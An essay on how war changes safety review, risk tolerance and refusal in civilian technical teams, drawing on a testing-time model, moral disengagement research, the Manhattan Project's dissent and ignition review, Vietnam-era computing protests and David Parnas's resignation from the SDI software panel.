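# How wartime mobilization changes safety and ethics norms in civilian software teams

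## What changes in a software team when a country goes to war

Mobilization moves civilian staff into war work. In the Second World War it took university physicists into the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Since 2022 it has reached app developers in Ukraine, start-up employees in Israel and the companies that build large AI models. These people come from workplaces with their own safety rules, where colleagues read each other's code, testers look for faults, and engineers can argue against shipping a product they think is dangerous. War changes these practices. Some of the changes are sensible responses to danger, but the danger is only an excuse for others, which lower standards.

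Civilians come to do war work in three ways. The state can call them up, usually as reservists, who are civilians with a continuing military duty. They can volunteer. Or their employer can sign a contract with the armed forces, in which case programmers can stay in their existing jobs and may not know where their code will be used.

A call-up can take many workers from an industry, as it did in Israel. In a poll by the Israel Innovation Authority (2023), a government agency, 70% of technology companies said in October 2023 that losing staff to reserve duty had affected their operations. CTech's *Survey*, reporting on the same poll of 500 companies, put the average share of employees drafted at about 10%. By December, technology workers made up 20% of reservists on duty, twice their share of the population, according to Finance Ministry figures in CTech's *High-tech workers comprise 20% of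 IDF reserves*. Volunteering involves fewer people but happens faster. Fortune (2022) described about twenty Ukrainian engineers, managers and entrepreneurs who left their jobs within hours of the Russian invasion and reported to the nearest military registration post. They became the "IT unit" of a mountain assault brigade, though they had little or no combat experience.

Three things can then change inside a team. Risk tolerance is the chance and size of harm that the team accepts when it releases or uses something. Review is any check that can delay, change or stop a release or a use, from a software test to a lawyer's approval. Refusal is declining work on grounds of conscience or safety, by writing a protest letter, leaving the task undone, resigning or leaving the country. The consequences of refusal depend on how a person came to do war work. A reservist who disobeys an order may go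 to prison, while an employee who objects to a contract risks losing a salary, so silence is weaker evidence of consent in an army unit than in a company.

### An ordinary release

In peacetime, several people check a change to a commercial program before it reaches all users. In a step called code review, a colleague of the programmer reads the change and can send it back. Automated tests run the program against known cases, and human testers try to break it. If the change touches passwords, payments or personal data, security engineers look for ways to attack it and lawyers check it against privacy law. The company then releases the change in stages, starting with a small share of users. Engineers watch for crashes and complaints before releasing it to the rest, and they restore the old version if something goes wrong.

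Many software teams work without code review or automated builds even in peacetime. In *Pandemic Programming*, Ralph, Baltes and colleagues (2020) asked software professionals in the spring of 2020 about their teams' practices. About 63% said that colleagues reviewed each other's changes, and about the same share said that a build system automated compilation and testing. A wartime team that ships without code review may therefore have done the same before the war, and only a comparison with its own earlier practices can show a change.

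Military use also weakens some of these safeguards without anyone deciding to drop them. A staged release depends on early users who can survive a failure and report it. Restoring the old version of a targeting program does not undo strikes already carried out with the new one.

### How long to test

Checking software before release can also cause harm by delaying a useful tool. If an air-raid warning app comes out a week late, people go a week without warnings. A simple model compares the harm from delay with the danger of a faulty release. The model uses invented numbers for illustration and does not describe how any team decides.

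Suppose that a tool prevents harm B on each day of use. A faulty release does harm D. The probability of a faulty release is p0 before any testing and p0·e^(−kt) after t days of testing, where k measures how quickly testing removes the danger. The total expected harm is then

B·t + D·p0·e^(−kt)

Each further day of testing adds B to the cost of delay and takes about k·p0·D·e^(−kt) off the expected harm from a fault. The team should stop when these are equal, which gives

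t = ln(k·p0·D/B)/k

If B is at least k·p0·D, the best t is zero. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) restates a formula of the same form, which Goel and Okumoto devised around 1980 to weigh the cost of testing against the cost of repairing faults after release. Their formula also makes zero testing the best choice if delay costs enough.

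With p0 = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Situation | B | D as the team counts it | Best testing time | Chance of a faulty release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little urgency | 1 | 1,000 | 30 days | 1% |
| Danger doubles | 2 | 1,000 | 23 days | 2% |
| Danger grows tenfold | 10 | 1,000 | 7 days | 10% |
| Danger grows twentyfold or more | 20 or more | 1,000 | none | 20% |
| Little urgency, half the harm ignored | 1 | 500 | 23 days | 2% |

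The team in the last row no longer counts harm to outsiders, such as civilians on the other side, which halves D. It ships on the same day, and with the same chance of a fault, as a team whose country is in twice the danger, so an observer could not tell the two teams apart by their release dates alone.

The two teams differ in who bears the harm. Suppose that outsiders would suffer half the harm from a fault, and that delay harms only the team's own side. When the team in the last row cuts testing from 30 days to 23, expected harm to its own side falls slightly, from about 35 to 33, because the week saved outweighs the extra faults. Expected harm to outsiders doubles, from 5 to 10. People on the team's own side therefore have little reason to notice that outsiders were left out of the count. When a wartime team shortens its testing, the reason may be that the danger has grown, that the team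 has stopped counting some of the victims, or both. At B = 10, a week of testing is justified if the team counts all the harm from faults, but none is justified if it counts only half.

Call-up can also take away the testers, which lowers k. If testing works at half speed, the best time at B = 1 rises from 30 days to 46, while at B = 10 it falls to zero because each day now adds too little safety to justify the delay. Commercial companies mostly seem to be in the slower position. The Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Survey Amidst the War* (2026) surveyed 637 executives and founders during the third week of fighting in March 2026. About 48% of companies had more than a quarter of their staff absent because of reserve duty, closed schools and security restrictions, and about 87% reported delays to development targets or product launches. The published figures do not show whether the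 products that were released had passed the usual checks.

The model treats release as the end of testing, but most software teams keep finding and fixing faults afterwards. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a paper on rewards for outsiders who report security flaws, cites work by Jiang and colleagues showing that testing after release can justify an earlier release and still reduce the number of failures over a product's life. This is a reasonable argument for releasing software early in a war if users can report faults and tolerate them. The argument is much weaker where one failure can kill many people, as the failure of a Patriot air-defence battery did in 1991. The model also takes B as given, although a rival's progress may raise it, a possibility studied in formal models of technology races.

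### How harm drops out of the count

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, the psychologist Bandura (1999) described how people do harm without giving up their moral standards. They suspend those standards in the particular case, which Bandura called moral disengagement. They may present the act as a duty, give it a milder name or compare it with something worse. They may pass responsibility to a superior or spread it across a group. They may also ignore the consequences, blame the victims or regard them as less than human.

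Spreading responsibility is probably the most relevant of these to software, because programmers nearly always work on parts. Bandura argued that once an enterprise divides its work into routine pieces, each harmless in itself, people focus on doing their own piece efficiently and stop thinking about the morality of the whole. One example in the article is a prison guard whose only task at 126 executions was to strap down the prisoner's legs. A programmer who improves an image classifier by two percentage points can be at least as far removed from how an army uses it.

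The experimental support comes from a study that Bandura, Underwood and Fromson published in 1975. Participants supervised a group of problem-solvers and chose how strong an electric shock to give them for poor work. No one received the shocks, but the supervisors did not know that. Some supervisors chose alone and others as a group, and the experimenters described the problem-solvers in humanizing, neutral or dehumanizing terms. Supervisors punished more harshly when they shared responsibility or had heard a dehumanizing description, and the combination had a much larger effect. Because the experimenters set the conditions, the study can establish cause and effect, but only over ten rounds in a laboratory, which is very different from months in a job.

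Bandura also pointed out that in this experiment and in Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, most people refused to behave cruelly when they had to inflict pain directly and could see the suffering. If that holds for engineers, whether they refuse to do harmful work depends partly on what their team sees of its product in use.

Evidence from actual wars is weaker. Reichert, in *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*, reviewed twelve articles and found that people who score higher on moral disengagement are more likely to support force. Most of the research consists of surveys. One national survey in the United States was under way when the attacks of 11 September 2001 took place. Moral disengagement was higher after the attacks, and statistically it accounted for their whole effect on support for military force. Reichert cautions that the study did not control for other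 influences and so shows correlation only. The most widely used scale in this research asks people whether they would accept force under fifteen conditions, so part of its correlation with support for force is built in. Such a survey also cannot distinguish a person who has stopped caring about victims from one who has correctly judged that the danger is greater, which is the same ambiguity as between a smaller D and a larger B. Bandura thought estimates of danger were themselves unreliable here, because a preference for violent options often biases people's judgement of how serious a threat is.

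A team can also misjudge the probability of a fault, even in peacetime. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, reconstructs how NASA decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on 28 January 1986. Engineers had known for years that the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, did not behave as designed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they made repairs, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Each review compared the latest evidence with what the previous review had accepted, so the limit moved a little every time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a breach of its own safety standards as normal because no disaster has followed.

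Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules, but the apparent violations turned out to be "actions completely consistent with NASA rules", as Times Higher Education quotes her. A full set of signatures in a wartime team therefore does not prove that the standard behind them held. Comparing the latest decision with the original limit tests whether it did. Vaughan studied one agency in peacetime and already knew the outcome. Her study can show how the process works but not how common it is. However, the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found the same pattern in both accidents.

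Before Vaughan's book, the usual explanation of Challenger was group loyalty. The psychologist Irving Janis had used the term groupthink for what happens when members of a group put harmony first and keep their doubts to themselves. The magazine Astronomy summarizes how social scientists applied the idea: the engineers who warned about cold weather came from an outside firm, and NASA staff, who had never lost a crew in flight, were overconfident. Two theories fit the same launch, so a single case can settle little. Loyalty could still plausibly affect teams in wartime. Where a tenth of the staff is serving in the military, an engineer who asks for another month of testing may seem to be letting colleagues down. Nobody appears to have measured this in software teams.

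A team can appear more united without anyone changing their mind, because objectors leave and willing people replace them. If five people on a team of twenty object to a military project, and four of them resign and the company replaces them with willing hires, open opposition falls from 25% to 5%. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the people quickest to leave a declining organization are often those who would have complained the loudest. If so, the team also loses the people most likely to speak up about safety problems.

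All Israel News reports that an average of 480 technology workers a month left Israel in the second half of 2022, 570 a month from January to September 2023, and 826 a month from the outbreak of war until July 2024. The rise began before the war, during a political conflict over the courts. The figures also don't show how many people left because they objected to military work, feared rockets, or had a better offer abroad.

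### What researchers have measured

There is almost no direct research on software teams in wartime. Brown, Ivanov and colleagues wrote in *Toward a Better Understanding of How to Develop Software Under Stress* (2018) that they knew of no significant research even on software development under stress in general. Their paper proposed experiments with brain-wave sensors and activity logs but reported no results.

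The closest study of an actual war is a master's thesis, *Business Continuity Management in Wartime* (Harkavenko, 2024). Harkavenko interviewed people responsible for continuity planning at five Ukrainian IT companies and had them rate eighteen risks for the periods before, during and after the first months of the invasion. Companies that already had plans were better prepared for the early shocks. At Payforce, a payments developer without a plan, the invasion disrupted all operations for a week or two. At Mono, a financial technology company, internal documents had needed paper approval at several levels. Mono built an electronic system because of the pandemic, and the system became even more useful when the war scattered its staff. In at least this one case, an approval process survived mobilization because the company had already rebuilt it. But the thesis is about how companies stay in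 business, and none of its research questions concerns code review or ethics. Harkavenko found the interviewees through personal contacts, and all five companies were still operating two years into the war.

A much larger survey covers a different emergency, the COVID-19 pandemic. For *Pandemic Programming*, Ralph and colleagues analysed 2,225 responses from people in 53 countries who had moved from an office to working at home because of COVID-19. The online questionnaire ran in twelve languages in March and April 2020. Respondents rated their wellbeing and productivity for the four weeks before the move and for the time since. Both had fallen slightly, with effect sizes of 0.12 and 0.13 on a scale (Cliff's delta) where 0 means that neither set of scores tends to be higher and 1 means that every earlier score is above every later one. Fear was associated with lower wellbeing, and poor preparation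 for disasters with lower productivity. Respondents chose to take part after seeing advertisements, and they rated the earlier period from memory. *Understanding Developers Well-Being and Productivity* (2021), a two-year study, cites evidence that perceived productivity did not change significantly on average.

The survey did not measure risk tolerance or refusal. Ralph and colleagues also chose not to investigate development methods, which they did not expect to explain the changes, so their figures on code review describe one moment rather than a trend. Because a pandemic has no enemy population, we can learn something from it about fear and disruption, but very little about victims whom a team might stop counting. The survey's own approval is a small example of review in an emergency. The research ethics board at Dalhousie University in Canada approved the questionnaire in less than 24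 hours and still had the power to reject it.

Most other knowledge of wartime teams comes from official statements, journalism and memoirs. Armies classify test results and accident reports, so the public often hears about a tool from the company that sells it or from someone who wants it stopped. Secrecy can hide careful checks as well as careless ones, so a legal review may have taken place even if there is no public record of it.

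Soldiers and employees who talk to reporters risk prosecution or dismissal, and many speak only anonymously, which keeps readers from judging how much they saw. People with a grievance are also more likely to contact a journalist than colleagues who thought the checks were adequate. Several anonymous accounts that agree are stronger evidence if the speakers worked in different units and did not reach the reporter through one another.

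Memoirs and later interviews are biased in the opposite direction, because they come from survivors and more often from projects that worked. A team that skipped its tests without consequences will remember the decision as ingenious, while people whose shortcut killed someone have good reason to stay quiet. Minutes, test logs and letters written before anyone knew the outcome are less biased in this way, but most of those from recent wars are still closed.

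## From the Manhattan Project to Vietnam, 1942–1970

The Manhattan Project's papers, by contrast, are largely open, and include petitions, ballots and memoranda from before the end of the war. The scientists who wrote them were physicists and chemists, not programmers, but they remain the standard comparison because the project turned university researchers into weapons builders within about three years, and many later explained why they had stayed.

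Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives another reason to study the wartime bomb programs. All five major powers in the war tried to develop the bomb, so historians can compare what happened in each. Ord also lists ways the bomb differs from newer technologies such as AI, which are not themselves weapons and which companies may develop instead of governments. These differences matter for recent calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

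### When the German threat ended

Britain began research on an atomic bomb soon after the war broke out, because its scientists feared that Germany would build one first. According to Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, they reasoned that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, had moral doubts about such research, but he recalled in a passage reprinted in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons* that they gave way when Germany overran Poland within a few weeks. Germany had practically abandoned its own bomb project by 1942, but the Allies did not learn this until two years later.

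*Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay by Rotblat, describes how the Manhattan Project lost its original purpose while he was at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the project's head, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies of the United States. Late that year it became clear that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

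When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The agents had included dates and details that were easy to disprove. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still told Rotblat not to discuss his reason for leaving with anyone. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who had been left behind in Poland.

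Holdren, in *Retrospective*, called Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. He may well be right, but anyone else who left for the same reason could have received the same order, and the files would then show only another personal departure.

Oppenheimer later estimated that Los Alamos had a thousand or more scientists. Rotblat gave several reasons why they stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others were prepared to wait until peace came, because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Rotblat added that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed many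 people's minds about using the bomb.

Rotblat thought that these people together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used. That is close to what Bandura called passing responsibility to a superior. The scientists who postponed the question, by contrast, accepted that it was theirs to answer, but put off answering it until a time when the bomb would already exist. Rotblat pieced these motives together from conversations, some held long afterwards, and may have been too harsh on the people who stayed.

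J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, described the same postponement in 1954, at a hearing on whether to withdraw his security clearance. He testified that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it only once it works (transcript in Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002). He was speaking mainly about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 an advisory committee he chaired had opposed a crash programme to build one, partly on moral grounds. By early 1951 the physicists knew much more about how to build it, and Oppenheimer doubted that the committee would have written the same report with that knowledge. The committee's later reports on the weapon never returned to the moral issues.

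Oppenheimer said that the same had been true of the atomic bomb, and that nobody, as far as he knew, had opposed making it. His testimony warrants some caution, because the charges against him included obstructing the hydrogen bomb's development, and he had reason to play down moral objections.

Oppenheimer also testified that work at Los Alamos sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Groves rejected design changes that would have used the bomb material more efficiently, because any delay was unacceptable. Delay still mattered because people were dying every day in the war with Japan, but the scientists could not judge how much it mattered. They depended on the government that was going to use the bomb for their sense of urgency. "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan," Oppenheimer said, and they believed that an invasion was inevitable because they had been told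 so.

### Dissent in Chicago

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group advising the Secretary of War, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton reported this to the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had developed reactors for making plutonium. A group of the laboratory's scientists then formed a committee to study how the bomb should be used, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

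*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) presented the committee's findings ten days after the decision. The committee's seven members warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years. They feared that a surprise attack would make an international agreement against such weapons harder to reach, and recommended a demonstration in an uninhabited area instead.

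A panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, advised the government on the same question. The panel said it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use (quoted in Ptak, 2008). Oppenheimer recalled in 1954 that the panel had also said it had no special competence to decide such a question. The panel doubted that exploding a bomb over a desert would impress anyone, though no bomb had yet been exploded.

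The physicist Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then organized a petition. In the first version, dated 3 July 1945, he asked the president to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" (Mitchell, *The First Nuclear Protest*). In his cover letter, he urged colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos to take a moral stand, and pointed out that many people condemned Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*).

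The final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July and carries 70 signatures, including his. It was milder than the first version in that it accepted that the United States might use the bomb if Japan knew the detailed terms and still refused to surrender. Even then, it asked the president to weigh the moral responsibilities.

The petition never reached President Truman. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Groves held it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret, and the secretary did not see it either. Groves had meanwhile been looking for grounds to act against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter in which Groves asked Winston Churchill's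 science adviser about an earlier meeting with Szilard.

Compton also asked for a poll. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes on five courses of action.

| Course of action | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective, at minimum human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
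| Give a demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work secret and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the vote to "Thursday, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Thursday 12 July is more likely, and Ptak places the vote before the first atomic test on 16 July. About 250 scientists worked at the laboratory. Daniels took the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some of their staff, so the chiefs had some influence over who voted.

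The same figures can support opposite conclusions. About 85% preferred something other than immediate full use, yet 61% chose one of the two options that allowed immediate military action in Japan. The interpretation depends largely on what the 69 people in the largest group understood by a "military demonstration", which could mean an explosion over empty land or the bombing of a naval base. Only 19 people wanted to withhold military use altogether. None of the five options mentioned Japanese casualties, and the first mentioned only American military losses. The ballot therefore left out harm to outsiders, which the team in the earlier model also stopped counting.

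Oppenheimer agreed that Chicago was the centre of the debate and remembered very little talk of it at Los Alamos, where people "always assumed, if they were needed, they would be used". One likely reason is that Chicago had finished most of its part, while Los Alamos was rushing to prepare the first test. The directors also behaved differently. Compton told the Chicago staff what the Interim Committee had decided and asked for their views. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller, who later led the push for a hydrogen bomb, received Szilard's appeal and did not circulate it. Teller later said that Oppenheimer had advised against it, but by then the two had fallen out and Teller had testified against Oppenheimer.

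Some chemists at Oak Ridge supported the petition while plants there were still producing uranium for the bomb, which suggests that spare time was not the whole explanation. With only three sites to compare, the effect of workload is hard to separate from that of the directors.

The dissent came too late to affect whether the bomb was built. Neither the petition nor the poll included a request to stop work, and neither had the power to delay an attack, so they were not a form of review.

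### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

One safety question did get a proper review. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Each fusion would release energy and heat the surrounding air, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to take a train to see Compton, who was staying at a lake in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942, which fits the Berkeley meeting better than the July 1943 date in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023). Hans Bethe, who became head of the theory division at Los Alamos, checked Teller's work, found unjustified assumptions and judged a runaway reaction extremely unlikely.

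The calculation compares two rates. Fusing nuclei release energy into the hot air. Electrons lose energy by giving off X-rays when they pass close to nuclei, and because air is transparent to X-rays, that energy escapes. The physicists called the ratio of the two the safety factor:

S(T) = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

Here T is the temperature. The reaction can sustain itself only if S falls below 1.

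Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose pessimistic values. They treated the whole cross-section of the nucleus as a target and assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electron volts, the most they thought possible. Even so, S was about 60 at roughly 35 billion degrees, more than a hundred times the temperature they expected from a fission bomb. S fell to about 1.6, a small margin, at around 116 billion degrees, a temperature that no bomb then planned could reach.

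Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up this analysis in August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. In the abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, they called the fall in the safety factor the "only disquieting feature". Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but historians know it only from references, so the exact argument that satisfied people before the first test is uncertain.

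The 1946 paper ended by recommending more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. That support came in the early 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reactions with a purpose-built accelerator and found that nitrogen fused less readily than the paper had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke add that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered.

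The popular story that the danger was just under three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who attributed that limit to Compton. Nautilus reports that Bethe called the claim nonsense and said that ignition was "simply impossible". The calculation supports Bethe, although the caution at the end of the 1946 paper suggests slightly less certainty.

This review probably went ahead despite the rush because it caused almost no delay. Teller raised the danger three years before there was a bomb to test, and a few theorists could study it while everyone else kept working. The possible victims also included the scientists, their families and the government that employed them, so nobody could ignore the harm. Groves had no such reason to accept design changes in 1945, when they would have delayed a nearly finished weapon. The review was not independent, however,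 because Bethe, Teller and Konopinski were all working on the bomb, and secrecy kept outside physicists from checking their reasoning before the test.

### Vietnam

The Vietnam War was the first in which people organized as computer professionals. The American military relied on computers for some of its bombing. In Operation Igloo White, the Air Force dropped sensors along supply routes in Laos, and IBM computers in Thailand processed their signals to help find targets. In 1968 opponents of the war founded Computer Professionals for Peace, later renamed Computer People for Peace. The group published a newsletter, *Interrupt*, and pressed the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, to oppose the war.

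In 1969 the association asked its members whether to change its constitution so that it could comment and act on deeply political and social questions. Most who voted said no. The result is poor evidence of their views on the war, because a member could oppose it and still want a technical society to stay out of politics. But the vote left objectors without the backing of their main professional body.

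On 4 March 1969, scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) stopped research for a day to discuss the military uses of science. About fifty faculty members had backed a statement calling for research to shift from military technology to environmental and social problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists grew out of their group. Some of the military work they opposed took place at MIT itself, where the Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles as well as for the Apollo spacecraft.

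Engineers could refuse military work more easily during the Vietnam War than in 1945. North Vietnam could not invade the United States, so an engineer who stopped work did not leave family or neighbours in danger, although American soldiers might have needed the equipment. By August 1968 a small majority of Americans told pollsters that sending troops had been a mistake, so an objector could expect to find colleagues who agreed. The MIT protesters could also argue in public and invite the press. During the Manhattan Project, Rotblat had not been allowed even to discuss leaving, and the Chicago scientists could send their petition only through official channels because the bomb's existence was secret.

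Refusing defence work could still be dangerous for young men, because some defence jobs brought a draft deferment and a man who resigned from one risked being sent to the war he objected to. Joining a one-day stoppage was a much smaller sacrifice, and many of those who took part did not work on weapons.

The protests led MIT to decide in 1970 to give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, which became the independent Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in 1973. The laboratory continued its missile work, and there were fewer objectors nearby.

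## Missile defence and the Patriot failure, 1983–1991

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars, aimed at a shield against Soviet missiles, with sensors and weapons in orbit and on the ground. The United States was not at war and drafted no one for the programme. Researchers joined through contracts, and many had to decide whether to take the money before anyone knew whether such a shield could work.

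Computers would have to detect launches, calculate where the missiles were heading, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had hit, all during an attack that might last only half an hour. According to a news article in the journal Science, quoted in the chapter *Star Wars*, this would take up to 100 million lines of error-free code. Nobody could test the program against a real attack beforehand, so it would have to work the first time.

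### Parnas's resignation

The SDI office appointed nine scientists, at $1,000 a day, to advise it on battle computing. One was David Parnas, an American professor at the University of Victoria in Canada who had spent years working on software for Navy aircraft. He attended the first meeting, then resigned on 28 June 1985, enclosing eight short essays with his letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, he was the first scientist hired by the office who was known to have quit.

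Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by explaining why software is less reliable than older engineering products. Analogue circuits behave according to continuous functions, so a small change in the input makes a small change in the output. A large program lacks this continuity and has an enormous number of separate states. Testers cannot try them all, and success in one state is little evidence of success in the next. Programs therefore become reliable through use and correction. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to make changes, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

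Programmers could not correct a missile shield's software during a battle, which would be over before anyone could find a fault, let alone fix it. The attacker would choose the decoys and might change them on the day, so programmers would have to guess what the software must recognize. The attack could also destroy part of the computer network, and nobody could predict which part. The calculations had strict deadlines, but their number would depend on the attack. Parnas accepted that such a system might conceivably work, but he argued that nobody would ever have good grounds for believing it would, and that a country that could not trust its shield would still have to fear nuclear weapons.

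He was also skeptical of proposed solutions such as artificial intelligence and mathematical proof. The artificial intelligence of the time often copied experts' rules of thumb, and he doubted that anyone was an expert at telling warheads from decoys in flight. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof can show only that a program meets its specification, which in this case might itself be wrong. Programmers have since proved much larger programs correct, but those proofs still depend on the specification being right.

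Parnas wrote in his resignation letter that scientists and engineers had a duty to tell the president that "we have no technological magic" to do what he asked (quoted in Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, New York Times). Parnas presented this as a professional judgement, not a political one. He had never objected to defence research, had done a good deal of it, and remained a consultant to the Navy. This made his refusal hard to dismiss, because nobody could attribute it to pacifism.

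One of the essays did raise a moral question. Colleagues had told Parnas that they knew the software could not be built, but that the project should continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether it was honest to accept money the public was spending in a hope the recipients did not share. He said he was no expert on such questions and offered no answer, but his resignation strongly suggests that he thought it was not honest.

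Parnas was blunter two years later in an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987). He said that scientists who knew the president's version of SDI was not real kept telling him "but it is good for my laboratory". He also said that the officers running the programme left the question of what served peace to some higher authority, as Rotblat had said of most scientists at Los Alamos. Parnas had expected to lose his military contracts for speaking out and was surprised to keep them. By 1987 he wanted no more contracts from the American armed forces, though he would still consider work that made smaller countries safer.

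Parnas's politics had plainly shifted by then, but that does not make his technical argument of 1985 political. Technical and political questions are less separate than he suggested, however, because how reliable the software must be depends on the missile shield's purpose, which is a matter of policy. Parnas judged the software against the president's stated aim.

### The Eastport reply

The panel continued without him and reported in December as the Eastport Study Group. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) gave the SDI office the answer it wanted, that technology "within the next several years" could make the software possible. But the panel agreed that software of this size would certainly contain errors and that no full-scale test was possible short of a war. It told the office not to expect a "magic bullet" from artificial intelligence, automatic programming or mathematical proof. It also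 judged the designs contractors had shown it infeasible, because the software they needed was too complicated to build or test properly. The contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an extra that would cost less than 5% of the total.

The panel proposed a design that gave the software less to do. Small groups of satellites would fight largely on their own once a central command had authorized them to fire. They would shoot at some missiles twice and miss others, but the panel's rough simulations suggested that this would take only about 20% more shots than perfect coordination. The design would also let engineers test one group and infer how the whole system would perform. Planners already reasoned this way about their own nuclear missiles. If a missile hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, they expected a similar proportion in a war.

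That inference works only if the groups fail independently. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures come from a single shared fault, it is 10%. The panel saw the problem and wanted different suppliers to write different software, but it also asked for research into whether separate teams tend to make the same mistakes. Different software would help little if a new kind of decoy fooled every group at once. The panel also wanted to keep some central coordination, for example to stop too many warheads from getting through to one area. It admitted that engineers would have to rely on simulations to test this coordination, and a simulation includes only the attacks that its designers have thought of.

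Parnas was right about the limits of testing, and the panel conceded nearly all of that argument. It also correctly argued that feasibility depends heavily on how much coordination the design demands, which his essays hardly explored. Much of their remaining disagreement came from different goals. The panel expected early versions only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, which an unreliable system could do. It also hoped that a later system would free the United States from relying solely on its own missiles for deterrence. That would require far more confidence in the system, and for that goal Parnas's objection still seems stronger to me.

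Parnas also complained that every member of the panel stood to profit if SDI continued. That is a reason to read the panel's optimism with care, though it cannot explain why the panel criticized the contractors so harshly. The argument was never tested in practice because, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, the United States did not build the system.

### Refusing the money

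Parnas resigned alone, but organized opposition had already begun. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility to a mailing list about nuclear war that researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started in 1981. The group became a non-profit in 1983 and soon had chapters across the United States. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, a computerized air-defence system. Some members had been influenced by the Vietnam-era group Computer People for Peace.

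The members debated whether to argue that military computing of this kind was wrong or that it would not work. In public they mostly made the second argument, because computer scientists could make it with authority and people who disagreed about the Cold War could support it. But a purely technical objection no longer holds if the technology improves. Xerox managers neither supported the group nor threatened anyone, and most members had secure jobs, but activists who worked on defence contracts risked their security clearances.

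In mid-June 1985, two weeks before Parnas resigned, the physicists David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund began circulating a pledge at Cornell "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". Their colleague David Mermin told Physics Today that every application for the money would give Congress an implicit scientific endorsement of the programme. Refusing the money would withhold that endorsement even if the research itself was harmless.

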